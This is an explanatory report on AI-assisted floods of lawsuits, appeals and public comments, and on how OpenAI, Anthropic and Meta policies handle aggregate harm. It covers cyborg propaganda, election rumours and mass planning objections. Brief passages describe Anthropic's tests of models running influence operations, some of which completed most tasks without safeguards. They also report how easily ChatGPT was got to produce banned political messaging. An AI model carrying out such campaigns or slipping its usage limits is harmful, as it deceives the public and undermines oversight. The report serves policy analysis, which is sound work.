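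The growth came mainly in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where a complaint is largely a well-organised account of what happened. Shah and Levy found almost no growth in patent or securities fraud cases, which require sustained expertise. They also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged only one of the 800 from before chatbots became widespread, but 18% of those from early 2026.

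The courts' workload grew faster than the number of cases. Shah and Levy counted the entries on court dockets, such as motions, responses and orders, that self-represented cases generated in their first 180 days. By mid-2025 the total per court was 158% above its average before chatbots, because there were more cases and each had more entries. In one example from The Decoder, a man used ChatGPT and Claude to write a new complaint and submitted 50 more filings. The court had to read and catalogue each one before Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case in a 14-page ruling. Schiltz ordered the shredding of any future filings from the man, but courts still have to handle other people's filings, and only Congress can create more federal judgeships.

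The surge does not seem to come from a few serial litigants. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs and found that complaints with signs of AI drafting were more likely to come from people who had not appeared in the sample before. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints with these signs, compared with 53.6% of comparable complaints without them.

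The timing, the types of case and the detector results make it likely that AI played a substantial part in the increase, but they don't prove it. Everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, and Shah and Levy make no causal claim. By Cohen-Sasson's count, the share of self-represented plaintiffs was already above its earlier average in the last four quarters before ChatGPT, at 13.06%, but it then climbed to 22.3% by the end of fiscal year 2025.

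More lawsuits may also be a good thing. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy do not conclude that AI is helping people reach court without a lawyer, even though their findings hint that it may be. The higher dismissal rate suggests that getting to court often does not lead to a remedy. Still, some of the filings that add to a judge's workload will come from people with valid claims who would otherwise have given up.

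### Which services are most exposed

Across their 84 cases, Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain so far to be moderate. They found overworked staff and requests for more money, but less disruption than some mass comment campaigns have caused. In the more serious cases, including the German social courts and objections to property valuations in the Netherlands, each successful request was worth money to the applicant or triggered work that the law required. The difficulty of applying, rather than any deliberate limit, had also kept demand down in these cases. For these reasons, Schmitz and colleagues expect tax offices and courts to be especially exposed.

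Other features affect how likely a surge is and how much damage it does. A rule that allows one tax return per person each year limits the number of requests, however easy they become. Standardised forms let computers process some cases automatically. A legal duty to examine every request in full makes services more vulnerable, as does a budget that assumes low take-up. Schmitz and colleagues drew these factors largely from theory and earlier surges, and say researchers still need to test how well the factors predict flooding.

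### What governments have done

Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the cases, usually with small measures such as guidance on AI use. Schmitz and colleagues also recorded three kinds of more substantial response.

| Response | Share of the 84 cases | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI to process requests | 25% | Analysing the sentiment of comments on local plans in the UK | Legal limits on automated decisions |
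| Adding friction | 17% | Blocking comments from certain internet addresses in Japan | Deters people who need the service |
| Redesigning the service | 15% | A service in South Korea for checking that case numbers are genuine | Major reforms can take years |

The quickest response to introduce is friction, which means making requests more expensive or difficult for everyone. Australia's government cited a wave of AI-generated requests when it considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, which people use to ask for official records. Opposition politicians called the plans undemocratic, according to a 2025 report in *The Guardian* cited by Schmitz and colleagues.

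Precedent suggests that friction usually works, although Schmitz and colleagues did not measure how well it worked in their cases. It most deters poor and less digitally skilled people, who may be the same people a chatbot has just helped to claim. It also does not necessarily make submissions shorter. US federal courts charge $405 to file a civil case, though they can waive the fee for people who cannot afford it, and self-represented cases have surged anyway.

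German politicians are now facing this choice. In November 2026 the justice ministers of the German states called for action against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee", according to the newspaper taz. The Hessian court had already suggested reconsidering free access, with legal aid for those who cannot pay. The court argues that people pursue even hopeless claims when they have nothing to lose. It also argues that court fees would raise lawyers' pay, so more lawyers would take such cases and could talk clients out of hopeless ones. But many of the claimants live on basic income support, and even a small fee could stop someone from challenging a decision that has left them without money for rent.

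The judges' association NRV (2026) proposes helping people to file through a simple digital route with assistance. In principle this could produce shorter and more accurate applications without turning anyone away, but it would take time to build. Schmitz and colleagues expect many governments to fall back on friction because nothing else is ready when a surge arrives. They recommend that governments check now which services are exposed, add digital identity checks to the most vulnerable ones and find out which responses the law allows. Identity checks would let governments limit requests per person, but would not help if the surge came from many people who each applied once.

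### Magazines and peer review

Overload can occur wherever a few qualified people must read what many others send. According to Shah and Levy, the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily closed in February 2023 after receiving five times its usual number of submissions, a surge attributed to AI. The magazine could close or hire more editors, but federal courts cannot simply refuse to hear cases.

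Scientific journals and conferences depend on peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before publication. Lovén (2026) argues in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities* that AI makes competent-looking papers easy to produce, while qualified reviewers' attention remains scarce. Reviewers can use AI too, and Lovén cites an estimate that it had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of reviews at recent AI conferences. If authors use AI to write more and reviewers use it to keep up, papers may get through review faster while acceptance becomes weaker evidence that they are sound.

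Lovén acknowledges that much of the strain predates chatbots. Submissions to the largest machine-learning conferences had grown several-fold over the past decade, and experiments had found that reviewers often disagreed about the same paper long before they had AI. The estimate of AI use covers only the reviews, so it does not measure how many extra submissions AI has produced.

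## How to read a usage policy for what it leaves out

Someone who uses a chatbot to write a sincere benefits appeal breaks no typical usage policy, even if thousands of such appeals together overwhelm a court. A common explanation is that usage policies depend on bad intent. Readers can test this by going through a policy and noting three things about each clause.

- The trigger is whatever has to happen before the clause applies. It may be the user's intent (to deceive someone), a type of content (a false statement about voting), a type of use (gambling), an effect (someone loses access to a service) or a volume (thousands of messages).
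- The unit of enforcement is what the company applies the clause to: one request, one account, a linked group of accounts, or all use of the service.
- The consequence is what the company does after a breach, such as sending a warning or closing the account.

Some clauses have two triggers. Companies also sometimes define a key word on a separate help page, so the reader has to follow the links.

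Once the notes are complete, a reader can test a clause by imagining that a thousand strangers each do the act in question once, in good faith. If none of them has broken the clause, it does not cover aggregate harm, and if all of them have, it covers the harm only by forbidding the act to everyone. A company that applies a clause to one user at a time cannot use it to allow the first 200 letters to a planning office and stop the rest.

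### Three policies, clause by clause

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists no changes concerning political use. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* governs Facebook and Instagram rather than a chatbot, but it is a useful comparison because Meta has spent years writing rules for groups of accounts.

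The table covers the clauses most relevant to political campaigns and overloaded services. The companies don't label their triggers, so some of these readings are debatable.

| Clause | Trigger | Unit of enforcement | Consequence | If a thousand sincere strangers each do it once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: political campaigning | Type of use and volume | One user | Loss of access or other penalties | Probably no breach |
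| OpenAI: lobbying | Type of use | One user | Same | Unclear, because the policy does not define lobbying |
| OpenAI: manipulating or deceiving people | Intent | One user | Same | No breach |
| OpenAI: interfering with access to critical services | Effect | One user | Same | Probably no breach |
| Anthropic: false or misleading political information | Type of content | One user | Warning, limits, suspension or termination | All in breach if the claim is false |
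| Anthropic: automated messages to voters or officials that hide their artificial origin | Volume and concealment | One user | Same | No breach |
| Anthropic: malicious activity across several accounts | Intent | Linked accounts | Same | No breach |
| Meta: coordinated inauthentic behaviour | False identities and evasion | Network of accounts | Removal of the network | No breach |

### How far the rules depend on intent

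OpenAI's ban on political campaigning covers honest campaigns as well as deceptive ones, although it appears in a list that begins with manipulation and deception. The company's help page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban applies to every user, including people with no official role in a campaign. It covers messages written for particular groups of voters even if a person checks each one before sending it. A volunteer who uses ChatGPT to write emails to 5,000 voters therefore breaks the rule even if the emails are accurate and polite.

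OpenAI says it limits these uses to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. That reason is about society as a whole, but the rule still applies to what each user does. A campaign that asks for 10,000 posts clearly breaks it, but if 10,000 supporters each ask for one post, probably none of them breaks it, because one post is hardly "scaled". However, OpenAI doesn't say how many messages count as scaled, and its examples of banned material include posts and comments.

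Lobbying is harder to classify because neither the policy nor the help page defines it. A broad reading could include a resident's letter to a councillor about a new road. If OpenAI enforced that reading, public offices would receive fewer AI-written letters, but only because OpenAI would refuse to help any resident write one.

OpenAI's policy comes closer to covering aggregate harm when it bans using its services to interfere with people's ability to "access critical services". Ten thousand appeals can delay a decision for someone who urgently needs money, and that interferes with access to a critical service in the ordinary sense of the words. But no single claimant noticeably lengthens the delay. OpenAI also bans automating high-stakes submissions, such as legal ones, without human review. That would rule out a program that files appeals unattended, but in most of the recorded cases of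 flooding, people used a chatbot only to write their submissions.

Anthropic's usage policy focuses more on deception. It bans fake personas, hidden sponsorship and websites that pretend to be independent of one another, but it has no general ban on campaigning or lobbying. Several of its clauses still apply whatever the user intends, including one that forbids generating or spreading "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts". A voter who honestly believed in 2020 that felt-tip pens spoiled ballots, and who asked Claude to write a post saying so, would have broken that clause as worded. Posting an accurate photo of ink bleeding through a ballot would not have broken it, even though such photos helped the false claim spread.

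Anthropic's rules on legal documents could also slow a surge of filings. A business that uses Claude to prepare documents for people to sign or file must have a qualified person review them first. Claimants who draft their own appeals probably fall outside this rule, because it concerns advice to others. Anthropic says it wrote these requirements to protect individuals, so they would not help a court that received too many well-reviewed filings.

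### Rules for one customer at a time

Most of these clauses are enforced against one customer at a time. OpenAI and Anthropic address "you", the person or business using the service, and respond to a breach by limiting that customer's access. Anthropic has a clause on activity across several accounts, but it applies to malicious coordination or to people who open extra accounts to get round the rules. Anthropic also tells customers who connect its models to machinery to consider the potential impact on "individuals, groups or populations", but that clause concerns harm done by one customer's equipment.

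OpenAI comes closest to an exception by reserving the power to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect "our service or users or anyone else". It does not have to find a breach first, so in principle it could limit appeal-writing while a court cleared a backlog. But the clause sets no level of harm at which OpenAI would have to act, and users could not predict when it would.

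Usage policies set rules for individual customers because customers must accept them, and customers can obey only rules about their own conduct. To obey a rule against adding to a backlog, for example, a customer would need to know how many other people were writing that week. Companies make promises about their own conduct in other documents, such as their frameworks for catastrophic risks. A usage policy that omits aggregate harm therefore leaves a gap only if no other document covers it.

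### From a broad political ban to a narrow one

Anthropic's earlier rules restricted far more people with benign aims. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in effect from that June, prohibited promoting or advocating "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". It also prohibited lobbying, including advocacy to officials on legislative, regulatory or policy matters. A student who asked for help with a leaflet supporting a cycle lane would have broken the policy, and arguably so would a resident who asked for help writing to the council against it.

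Anthropic narrowed the ban from September 2025. It had originally thought a broad ban appropriate because the effects of AI-generated content on democracy were unknown. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic still describes the risks to democracy as prominent, but says users had told it that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. It said it would instead prohibit uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes, or involved voter and campaign targeting.

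The 2026 policy has no specific clause on voter targeting, although its rules on privacy and surveillance would cover some forms of it. It still bans facilitating the disruption of electoral or civic processes. Someone who organised thousands of records requests to stop an election office from working might well breach that clause, but someone who filed a single request because they wanted the records probably would not.

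OpenAI has kept more of its older approach. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* reports that in 2023 the company banned everyone except grassroots advocacy groups from generating campaign materials in high volumes. On 20 October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, OpenAI restated its ban on scaled messaging. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says the ban continues while the public, policymakers and campaigns develop norms for using AI in politics. Both companies have cited uncertainty about AI's effect on politics, but only OpenAI still treats it as a reason to ban honest campaigning at scale.

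### How Meta narrowed its rule on coordinated accounts

Meta's rule began as a response to foreign interference in the 2016 US election. In 2017 the company, then called Facebook, published a paper about "false amplifiers", its term for inauthentic accounts that acted together to manipulate political discussion. A year later it adopted the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for groups of Pages or people who "work together to mislead others about who they are or what they're doing". *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook* (Rogers and Righetti, 2025) shows that the company initially applied the term to a wide range of networks, including commercial spammers.

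Facebook deliberately based its rule on inauthentic behaviour on how accounts behaved rather than on what people posted. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019), Gleicher, then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, explained that most posts in manipulation campaigns are not provably false and would be acceptable from authentic users. When fake accounts were central to a campaign, Facebook would also remove the real accounts directly involved in it.

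By 2022 the definition covered "adversarial threat actors" who used fake accounts and sophisticated tactics to influence public debate. In the current version, false identities must be central to the operation, and its operators must use adversarial methods to avoid detection or appear authentic. Meta has also deleted its bans on using inauthentic accounts to mislead people about how popular something is, or about who owns or controls a Page, according to the change log for its wider rule on inauthentic behaviour. Another change broadened the policy, because operators no longer need to have manipulating public debate as their main aim.

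Rogers and Righetti examined what such definitions leave in place. They started from a list of accounts that had shared content rated as problematic by fact-checkers, and looked for Facebook Pages and groups that had repeatedly shared the same links within a minute of one another. They found 743 Pages and groups in 19 networks. They classified one network, a set of anonymous Czech pages that all shared the same source, as an influence operation. The others included gambling advertisers and political activists. Some Pages with grassroots-sounding names shared posts from the Daily Wire, a US media company, without disclosing their connection to it. They shared in the same pattern as the Czech operation.

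Rogers and Righetti conclude that timing alone cannot separate authentic from inauthentic coordination, and that many networks Meta might once have removed can now stay under its narrower definition. They studied only the most tightly coordinated accounts on one platform, so their results don't show how common each type is. Meta can also act against such networks under other rules. By 2024, its *Inauthentic sharing* rule allowed it to reduce the reach of people and Pages that artificially boosted the same content through many seemingly separate accounts.

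Narrowing the rule makes a large difference to media companies and spammers but less to benign users. The rule hardly ever covered benign users because they seldom hide who they are. It also has little effect on cyborg propaganda, in which real people post messages that a campaign organiser's AI has written for them.

Some critics would change the rule, but their version still wouldn't cover sincere people. The research notes *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* summarise an argument by Thiele and colleagues that the real problem is manipulative intent and that deception is the wrong thing to look for, partly because many platforms allow pseudonyms. A rule based on manipulative intent would cover a manipulator who used a real name, but it would depend on intent even more than Meta's does.

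### Meta's attempt at a rule for real accounts

The "Stop the Steal" movement, which claimed that fraud had cost Donald Trump the 2020 election, showed Facebook the limits of judging accounts separately. BuzzFeed News published the company's internal report on the movement in 2021. Facebook had disabled the first Stop the Steal group soon after it appeared on election night, but others quickly replaced it. Staff then assessed each group or Page separately and could remove it only once it had passed a threshold for violations. Most individual posts and comments broke no rule. The report concluded that Facebook had missed harm that was "more than the sum of its parts".

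The report's figures show organisers and ordinary members working together. About 67% of people who joined the groups did so through an invitation, and 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of the invitations. But 82% of inviters each invited fewer than ten people, and a third of those who joined found the groups themselves. The report acknowledged that it had been hard at the time to tell a coordinated attempt to discredit the election from free expression by frightened and confused users.

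In September 2021 Facebook introduced a rule against "coordinated social harm". In *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks*, Gleicher (2021) described its targets as networks of mostly authentic users who organise to break the platform's rules systematically. He wrote that a whole network could do far more harm than any one of its posts or accounts. Facebook could respond by reducing the network's reach or disabling its core accounts, Pages and groups.

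This moved enforcement from individual accounts to networks and dropped the requirement for false identities. But it still applied only when members repeatedly broke other rules, such as those against hate speech or health misinformation. It did not cover a large group whose members all followed the rules, however much harm their posts did together.

Facebook first applied the rule to Querdenken, a German movement against Covid-19 restrictions that the company linked to violence. It removed more than 150 Pages and groups, according to Verfassungsblog's *Facebook suspends accounts of German Covid-19-deniers* (2021). The commentary criticised the company for limiting expression with no legal basis beyond its own standards. Dawn's *The big delete* pointed out that Facebook did not show what harmful material remained on the platform, so outsiders could not easily judge what the removals had achieved.

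A month later, Facebook went further on harassment, announcing that it would remove coordinated mass harassment of people at heightened risk of offline harm, such as government dissidents, even if no post broke a rule by itself (Davis, 2021, *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment*). If an organiser persuaded a thousand people each to post one mildly hostile comment about the survivor of a shooting, Facebook could remove all the comments because of their combined effect. Of the rules considered here, this comes closest to covering aggregate harm. But it still requires coordination, so it would not clearly apply if the same thousand people had each decided to comment after watching the news.

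The September rule has since become much less prominent. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, covers AI security, fraud, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, terrorist organisations and companies that sell surveillance, but has no category for harmful networks of authentic users in general. Meta may still use the rule without reporting on it, but there is little public evidence of how often it does or with what results.

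### What Anthropic's election tests measure

AI companies test whether their models follow these policies, usually before release. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes a test with 600 prompts. Half were harmful requests that the model should decline, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half were legitimate requests that it should fulfil, such as help with campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time.

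Anthropic also simulated longer conversations in which a bad actor built an influence operation step by step, with fake personas or deceptive amplification. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. The company separately tested whether its models could plan and run such a campaign without human prompting. With safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks, and Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

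A model with millions of users can still fail many times after a perfect test score. If Anthropic's 300 harmful prompts had been a random sample of such requests, a run with no failures would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%. They weren't, so the actual rate could be higher or lower. Anthropic says it adds monitoring after release, which should catch some of the failures.

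More prompts would make that estimate more precise, but they would not help with aggregate harm, because the test counts contributions to that harm as successes. The model should help a resident write a sincere letter to an election office, and it earns a point for doing so. It would earn the same point for each of 50,000 such letters, even if the office could read only 5,000. The longer conversations don't address this either, because they simulate one person with bad intentions.

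A test for aggregate harm would have to examine many good answers together. Anthropic could, for example, have a thousand simulated voters with different views ask for help with an essay on the same ballot measure, then measure how similar the essays were. That could reveal whether the model narrows the range of arguments. To test whether an office would be overloaded, the company would also need to know how many people make such requests and how much the office can handle, which it can't learn from testing the model alone.

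### Reasons to keep rules narrow

Companies have good reasons to prefer rules about deception. One is fair notice, since an honest person can more easily tell beforehand whether they are about to break a rule against deceiving people than a rule about scale. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum titled *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a developer asked what "scaled use" meant and whether a firm that writes fundraising emails for dozens of campaigns could use the company's models. OpenAI's current help page bans campaign emails even when a person reviews them, which answers much of the question, but a volunteer writing to 40 neighbours still can't be sure where scale begins.

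Free expression is another reason a policy might leave out a limit on coordinated posting. Protest depends on many people delivering the same message, so it can look much like manipulation. Rogers and Righetti cite animal rights activists who receive instructions through a mailing list and flood selected social media pages with coordinated messages. People organising protests against authoritarian governments show similar patterns. When Facebook introduced its rule on authentic networks, its director of threat disruption, David Agranovich, said the company had to distinguish adversarial networks from "people who organically come together to organize for social change", as SpaceDaily reported. A limit on coordinated posting would not let the company make that distinction.

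The argument from enforceability is weaker. A company would struggle to justify closing an account because of what thousands of strangers did. But intent is also hard to prove from a few prompts, and volume is often easier to observe. In 2023 OpenAI told Semafor that it was building a classifier to flag requests for large amounts of text that seemed related to elections or lobbying. Meta's focus on false identities similarly gives its investigators something more concrete to look for than a motive.

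Whatever triggers a rule, the company still has to enforce it. The Washington Post found in 2023 that people could easily get ChatGPT to produce the targeted political messages that OpenAI prohibited. Researchers at the Mozilla Foundation needed about five minutes to make personalised campaign advertisements with an ordinary subscription, and concluded that OpenAI was not enforcing its ban.

The arguments about notice and expression are strong reasons not to punish benign users, but they are weaker objections to a limit that applies equally to everyone and implies no wrongdoing. Before the 2020 election, Facebook limited each person to 100 group invitations a day, after seeing groups opposed to Covid-19 quarantines grow quickly through mass invitations. Users have clear notice of such a cap if the company publishes it, and nobody has to judge the sender's motives or opinions. Even with the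 cap, Stop the Steal groups grew substantially.

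## Testing usage policies on three cases

In the first case, a false rumour spreads on election day; in the second, a campaign app writes posts for its supporters; in the third, ten thousand residents object to a housing development. People use chatbots in all three, and most of them mean no harm. Applying the OpenAI and Anthropic policies to each person involved shows where a new clause would and would not help.

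A policy can miss harm through a gap in wording or a gap in visibility. In the first, the company can see the conduct but no clause covers it, so better drafting would solve the problem. In the second, a clause covers the conduct, or easily could, but the company lacks a fact it needs to apply the clause, such as whether a claim is true or what thousands of other people are doing. In other cases, a policy is right to leave people alone.

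### A false rumour on election day

A poll worker carries a box of ballots out of a side door to take it to a central counting office, as the rules require. A voter sees this, and by midnight thousands of people believe that someone stole the box. Four kinds of user have asked a chatbot for help.

| User | Request | Is any clause broken? | What the company could know | What enforcement would achieve |
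|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness | Tidy up a post that describes the box and asks why it left | No, because the post is true | Only that someone saw a box | Suppress an accurate report |
| Chart-maker | Plot the official results from 9 p.m., when one candidate starts to catch up | Perhaps Anthropic's clause on misleading electoral information | That the chart starts late, but not why | Little, unless the model also explains the order of counting |
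| Translator | Translate a post that accuses officials of stealing the box | Probably the same Anthropic clause | That the post makes an unproven accusation | Send the user to another translation tool |
| Thousands of sharers | Write a short comment to go with the post | The same clause if the comment repeats the accusation, none if it only asks a question | That many people are suddenly asking about one subject | Suspend some accounts after the rumour has spread |

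None of these people breaks OpenAI's rule against deceiving others, because they all believe the rumour. OpenAI also bans election interference, but neither its policy nor its page on campaigning defines the term, and an honest mistake would not normally count as interference.

Anthropic's clause on electoral information doesn't require intent, so it covers much more. But it is hard to apply in time, because at 9 p.m. hardly anyone outside the counting office knows why the box left. A model that refused to repeat any unproven accusation about an election would turn away people reporting real fraud and a fact-checker who needed the post translated.

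The company also sees only part of what is happening. The witness may use ChatGPT and the chart-maker Claude, while most sharers just press a button to repost. The company also usually can't tell which users have the large followings that helped the 2020 rumours spread.

The company can do most through its model's answers. If the chart-maker's figures show a late swing, the model can explain that some places count postal votes last and suggest saying so under the chart. It can do this without judging the user's motives, and a sincere user may be glad of it. The explanation won't reach people who never ask a chatbot, and the user can delete it.

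The rumour therefore mainly exposes a gap in visibility. OpenAI's policy also has a gap in wording, because it has no clear rule against false claims about voting that users sincerely believe. Copying Anthropic's clause would help with rumours that someone has already disproved, but not with a new one on the night.

### A campaign app that writes its supporters' posts

In *Puppets or partners?*, Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) imagine a campaign app that notifies 5,000 supporters that their side is losing the argument over a tax bill and offers each of them a post in their own style. Supporters can publish the post with two taps, and within minutes the subject is trending as if the public had reacted spontaneously.

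In a cyborg propaganda campaign, an organiser decides on the message, sometimes using software that monitors public debate. An AI model then rewrites it in thousands of versions to suit supporters' backgrounds and writing styles. The supporters, who are real people with verified accounts, approve and publish the posts. The organiser can use the public's reactions to adjust the next message.

Organisers have long tried to pass off centrally run campaigns as grassroots support, known as astroturfing. Large campaigns used to rely on templates, so platforms could find them by looking for identical posts. Writing a different message for each supporter used to take a lot of work, but AI now does it for almost nothing.

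Several products already do some or all of this. Act.IL, a pro-Israel app that was active until 2022, organised civilians to amplify political messages. Greenfly advertises that it can "synchronize an army of advocates", though Kunst and colleagues treat such marketing as evidence of what a company offers, not of what customers have done with it. Leaked documents from the Chinese firm GoLaxy describe a system that profiles political targets and generates content, including for campaigns against Hong Kong's 2020 protest movement and around Taiwan's 2024 election. These documents are good evidence for the AI side of the model but, as the paper summarises them, not for the use of willing supporters. LogiVote, the closest match, writes a different comment for each user to post from their own account, and a journalist's investigation confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

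#### Why rules about bots don't apply

Rules that separate humans from bots miss these campaigns because the accounts belong to real people. California's Bot Act, for example, requires automated accounts to identify themselves when they are used to influence people about politics, but a supporter who taps "post" is not an automated account. The EU's AI Act requires organisations to disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest but exempts text that a person has reviewed, and Kunst and colleagues argue that a quick check could be enough to qualify. They add that such campaigns escape Meta's rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because Meta has narrowed it to "adversarial threat actors" and these supporters are ordinary people posting under their own names.

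Kunst and colleagues also say that Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts, is built on the difference between humans and bots. That claim is less convincing, because the law applies whether users write their posts themselves or automate them.

#### Distortion or a fair pooling of influence

Kunst and colleagues consider two opposing views of such apps. Critics can say that supporters become "cognitive proxies", who lend their names to someone else's words. Readers think they are hearing thousands of independent opinions and may mistake them for the majority view. On this account, the main wrong is that the organiser stays hidden, which would be wrong even if every supporter agreed with every word.

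Defenders can compare the app to a trade union. Advertisers and influencers already drown out ordinary people, who may be heard only if they act together. AI also helps people who struggle to put their opinions into words, and they can edit the draft before posting it. Under an authoritarian government, thousands of critics who post at once are harder to punish than one who speaks first.

Kunst and colleagues think the defence could be right, but only under four conditions. Poorer groups must be able to use the tools on roughly the same terms as rich ones. Supporters must be able to see who is behind a message and who pays for it. They must also have a real chance to change the text. Finally, the operator must be identifiable and follow the same disclosure rules as other political spenders. Kunst and colleagues conclude that commercial products meet none of these conditions. Their evidence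 comes from marketing, leaked documents and journalism, so it shows more about how companies design these products than about how supporters use them. They acknowledge that researchers dispute how far influence operations change people's opinions, and base their argument on how hard such campaigns are to detect or deter.

#### What the AI companies' policies cover

If the app campaigned for a candidate, party or ballot measure, its organiser would clearly break OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging, which also covers connecting campaign content to outside distribution tools. But a tax bill before a legislature is not a ballot measure. OpenAI's loosely worded ban on lobbying might apply, although these posts address the public rather than officials. OpenAI also lists "astroturfed activity" as an example of banned campaigning, but on a page about elections.

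Anthropic bans building tools for deceptive campaigns and intentionally hiding who sponsors messages meant to influence public opinion. An organiser who told supporters to keep the app secret would break these rules. It is less clear whether an organiser who only left the app's name off the posts would break them.

The supporters probably break neither policy. They know where the text came from, agree with it and publish one post each. The AI company may not know who they are, because its customer is the business that runs the app. Blocking one supporter would also remove only one of 5,000 posts.

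The organiser is much easier to notice, because one business account sends thousands of requests to rewrite the same message in different people's voices. Advertising can also reveal such a business. Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics* describes a 2023 dispute between OpenAI and FiscalNote over how FiscalNote presented its products, one of which helps well-funded interests send targeted messages to elected officials. Some apps may also ask supporters to report the political views of friends and neighbours. OpenAI's privacy rules forbid profiling people this way without their permission, whatever the motive.

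Closing the organiser's account would immediately stop the supply of posts, at least until the organiser found another model. Some models are free to download and can be run privately, without any AI company seeing the requests. Social media platforms might still find the campaign. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) combined a detector of AI-written messages with patterns across users, times and topics, and found test campaigns planted in real data. Such patterns can suggest that accounts are acting together, but they don't show whether the account owners agree with the posts.

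#### Twenty thousand comments in California

A campaign in California closely resembled cyborg propaganda, although it used emails rather than social media. In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for much of southern California voted seven to five against a plan to put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The regulator normally receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but more than 20,000 objections to this plan arrived through CiviClick, a company that sells "AI-powered" advocacy. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, the consultant Matt Klink took credit for the campaign but did not say who had paid for it.

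The regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, three knew nothing about the letters and two had sent their messages. Five replies are too few to show which was more common. Writing in the name of people who never agreed is impersonation, which both OpenAI and Anthropic ban, so those letters would need no new rule. It isn't clear how CiviClick used AI, or whether the emails decided the vote, since Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the plan's opponents and a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge.

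State lawmakers later asked California's attorney general to investigate who was behind the campaign and whose interests it served, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). Both questions are about the organiser rather than the thousands of senders.

#### Three proposals for regulation

Kunst and colleagues also aim their proposals at organisers and platforms rather than at individual supporters.

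- Companies that run these apps would have to register as political action committees, the US groups that raise and spend money on elections and must disclose their funding. This would apply if the software writes or selects the posts, a central organiser controls their timing and targets, and a political actor pays for the service.
- Large platforms would have to give independent researchers data on when accounts post, how they are connected and how similar their posts are. EU law already gives researchers a right to some data, but platforms have delayed or refused requests, and the law doesn't clearly include these details.
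- International standards would require platforms to assess and reduce the spread of AI-written, centrally coordinated posts. Platforms could face fines if their recommendation systems promoted whatever drew the most attention and ignored signs of coordination. The hard part is defining those signs without penalising posts that are simply popular.

Registration seems the most practical of these in the United States, because it regulates money and disclosure rather than what people may say. But it applies only when a political actor pays for the service, so a pressure group that built its own app might not have to register.

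An AI company could adapt the same idea for its usage policy by requiring customers who generate many versions of one message for other people to post as their own to name the organiser in each post. The clause would cover messages about a tax bill as well as an election, and the company would not have to prove an intention to deceive. It would need an exception for people who would be in danger if the label exposed them, such as dissidents. The app is therefore mainly a problem with the policy's wording, at least while its organiser depends on an AI company that can see the requests.

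### Ten thousand letters of objection

Ten thousand residents, with nobody organising them, each ask a chatbot to help them object to a plan for 800 new homes. Each describes real worries about traffic or flooding, checks the letter and sends it once.

Neither policy has a clear rule against this, but two of Anthropic's clauses could incidentally apply to some residents. One forbids spreading misleading information about laws and procedures, which a resident could do by sending a letter that cites a legal precedent Claude invented. The other forbids people to "submit AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution". According to *What impact is AI having on planning systems?* (Duck, 2026), the Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals in England, requires people to disclose how they used AI, name the tool and take responsibility for accuracy. Someone who sent it an AI-written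 objection without disclosing this might therefore break Anthropic's policy too. Enforcing these clauses could make the letters more honest and accurate, but officials would still have 10,000 of them to read.

An AI company might notice many requests about the same development, especially if most residents used its chatbot. It would not know how many residents sent their letters or how many letters the council could handle. At ten minutes each, reading 10,000 letters would take almost 1,700 hours, or about a year's work for one planning officer. The work could take far less time if most of the letters raised the same few points.

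Refusing to help would most hurt residents who struggle to write such letters themselves. Duck notes that developers have long been able to hire consultants while residents could not, and that a service called Objector now sells objection letters based on planning policy for £45. But Duck also says that planning officers often receive large numbers of nearly identical letters, with legal claims that have little to do with the proposal. These can obscure better objections, and councillors may be swayed by the number of letters even when the arguments are weak. Duck gives no figures for how often this happens, and advises developers to concentrate on the substance of objections when they address a planning committee.

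Some public bodies that deal with planning have chosen to accept AI help. The Welsh Government's *How to use AI responsibly when preparing comments, evidence or submissions* (2026) describes AI help as positive when people use it correctly and openly. In England, the government has supported a pilot that uses AI to help group and summarise responses to local plans, which should leave officers more time for analysis, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). An AI company that stopped residents from using its chatbot would impose a restriction that these governments have not asked for.

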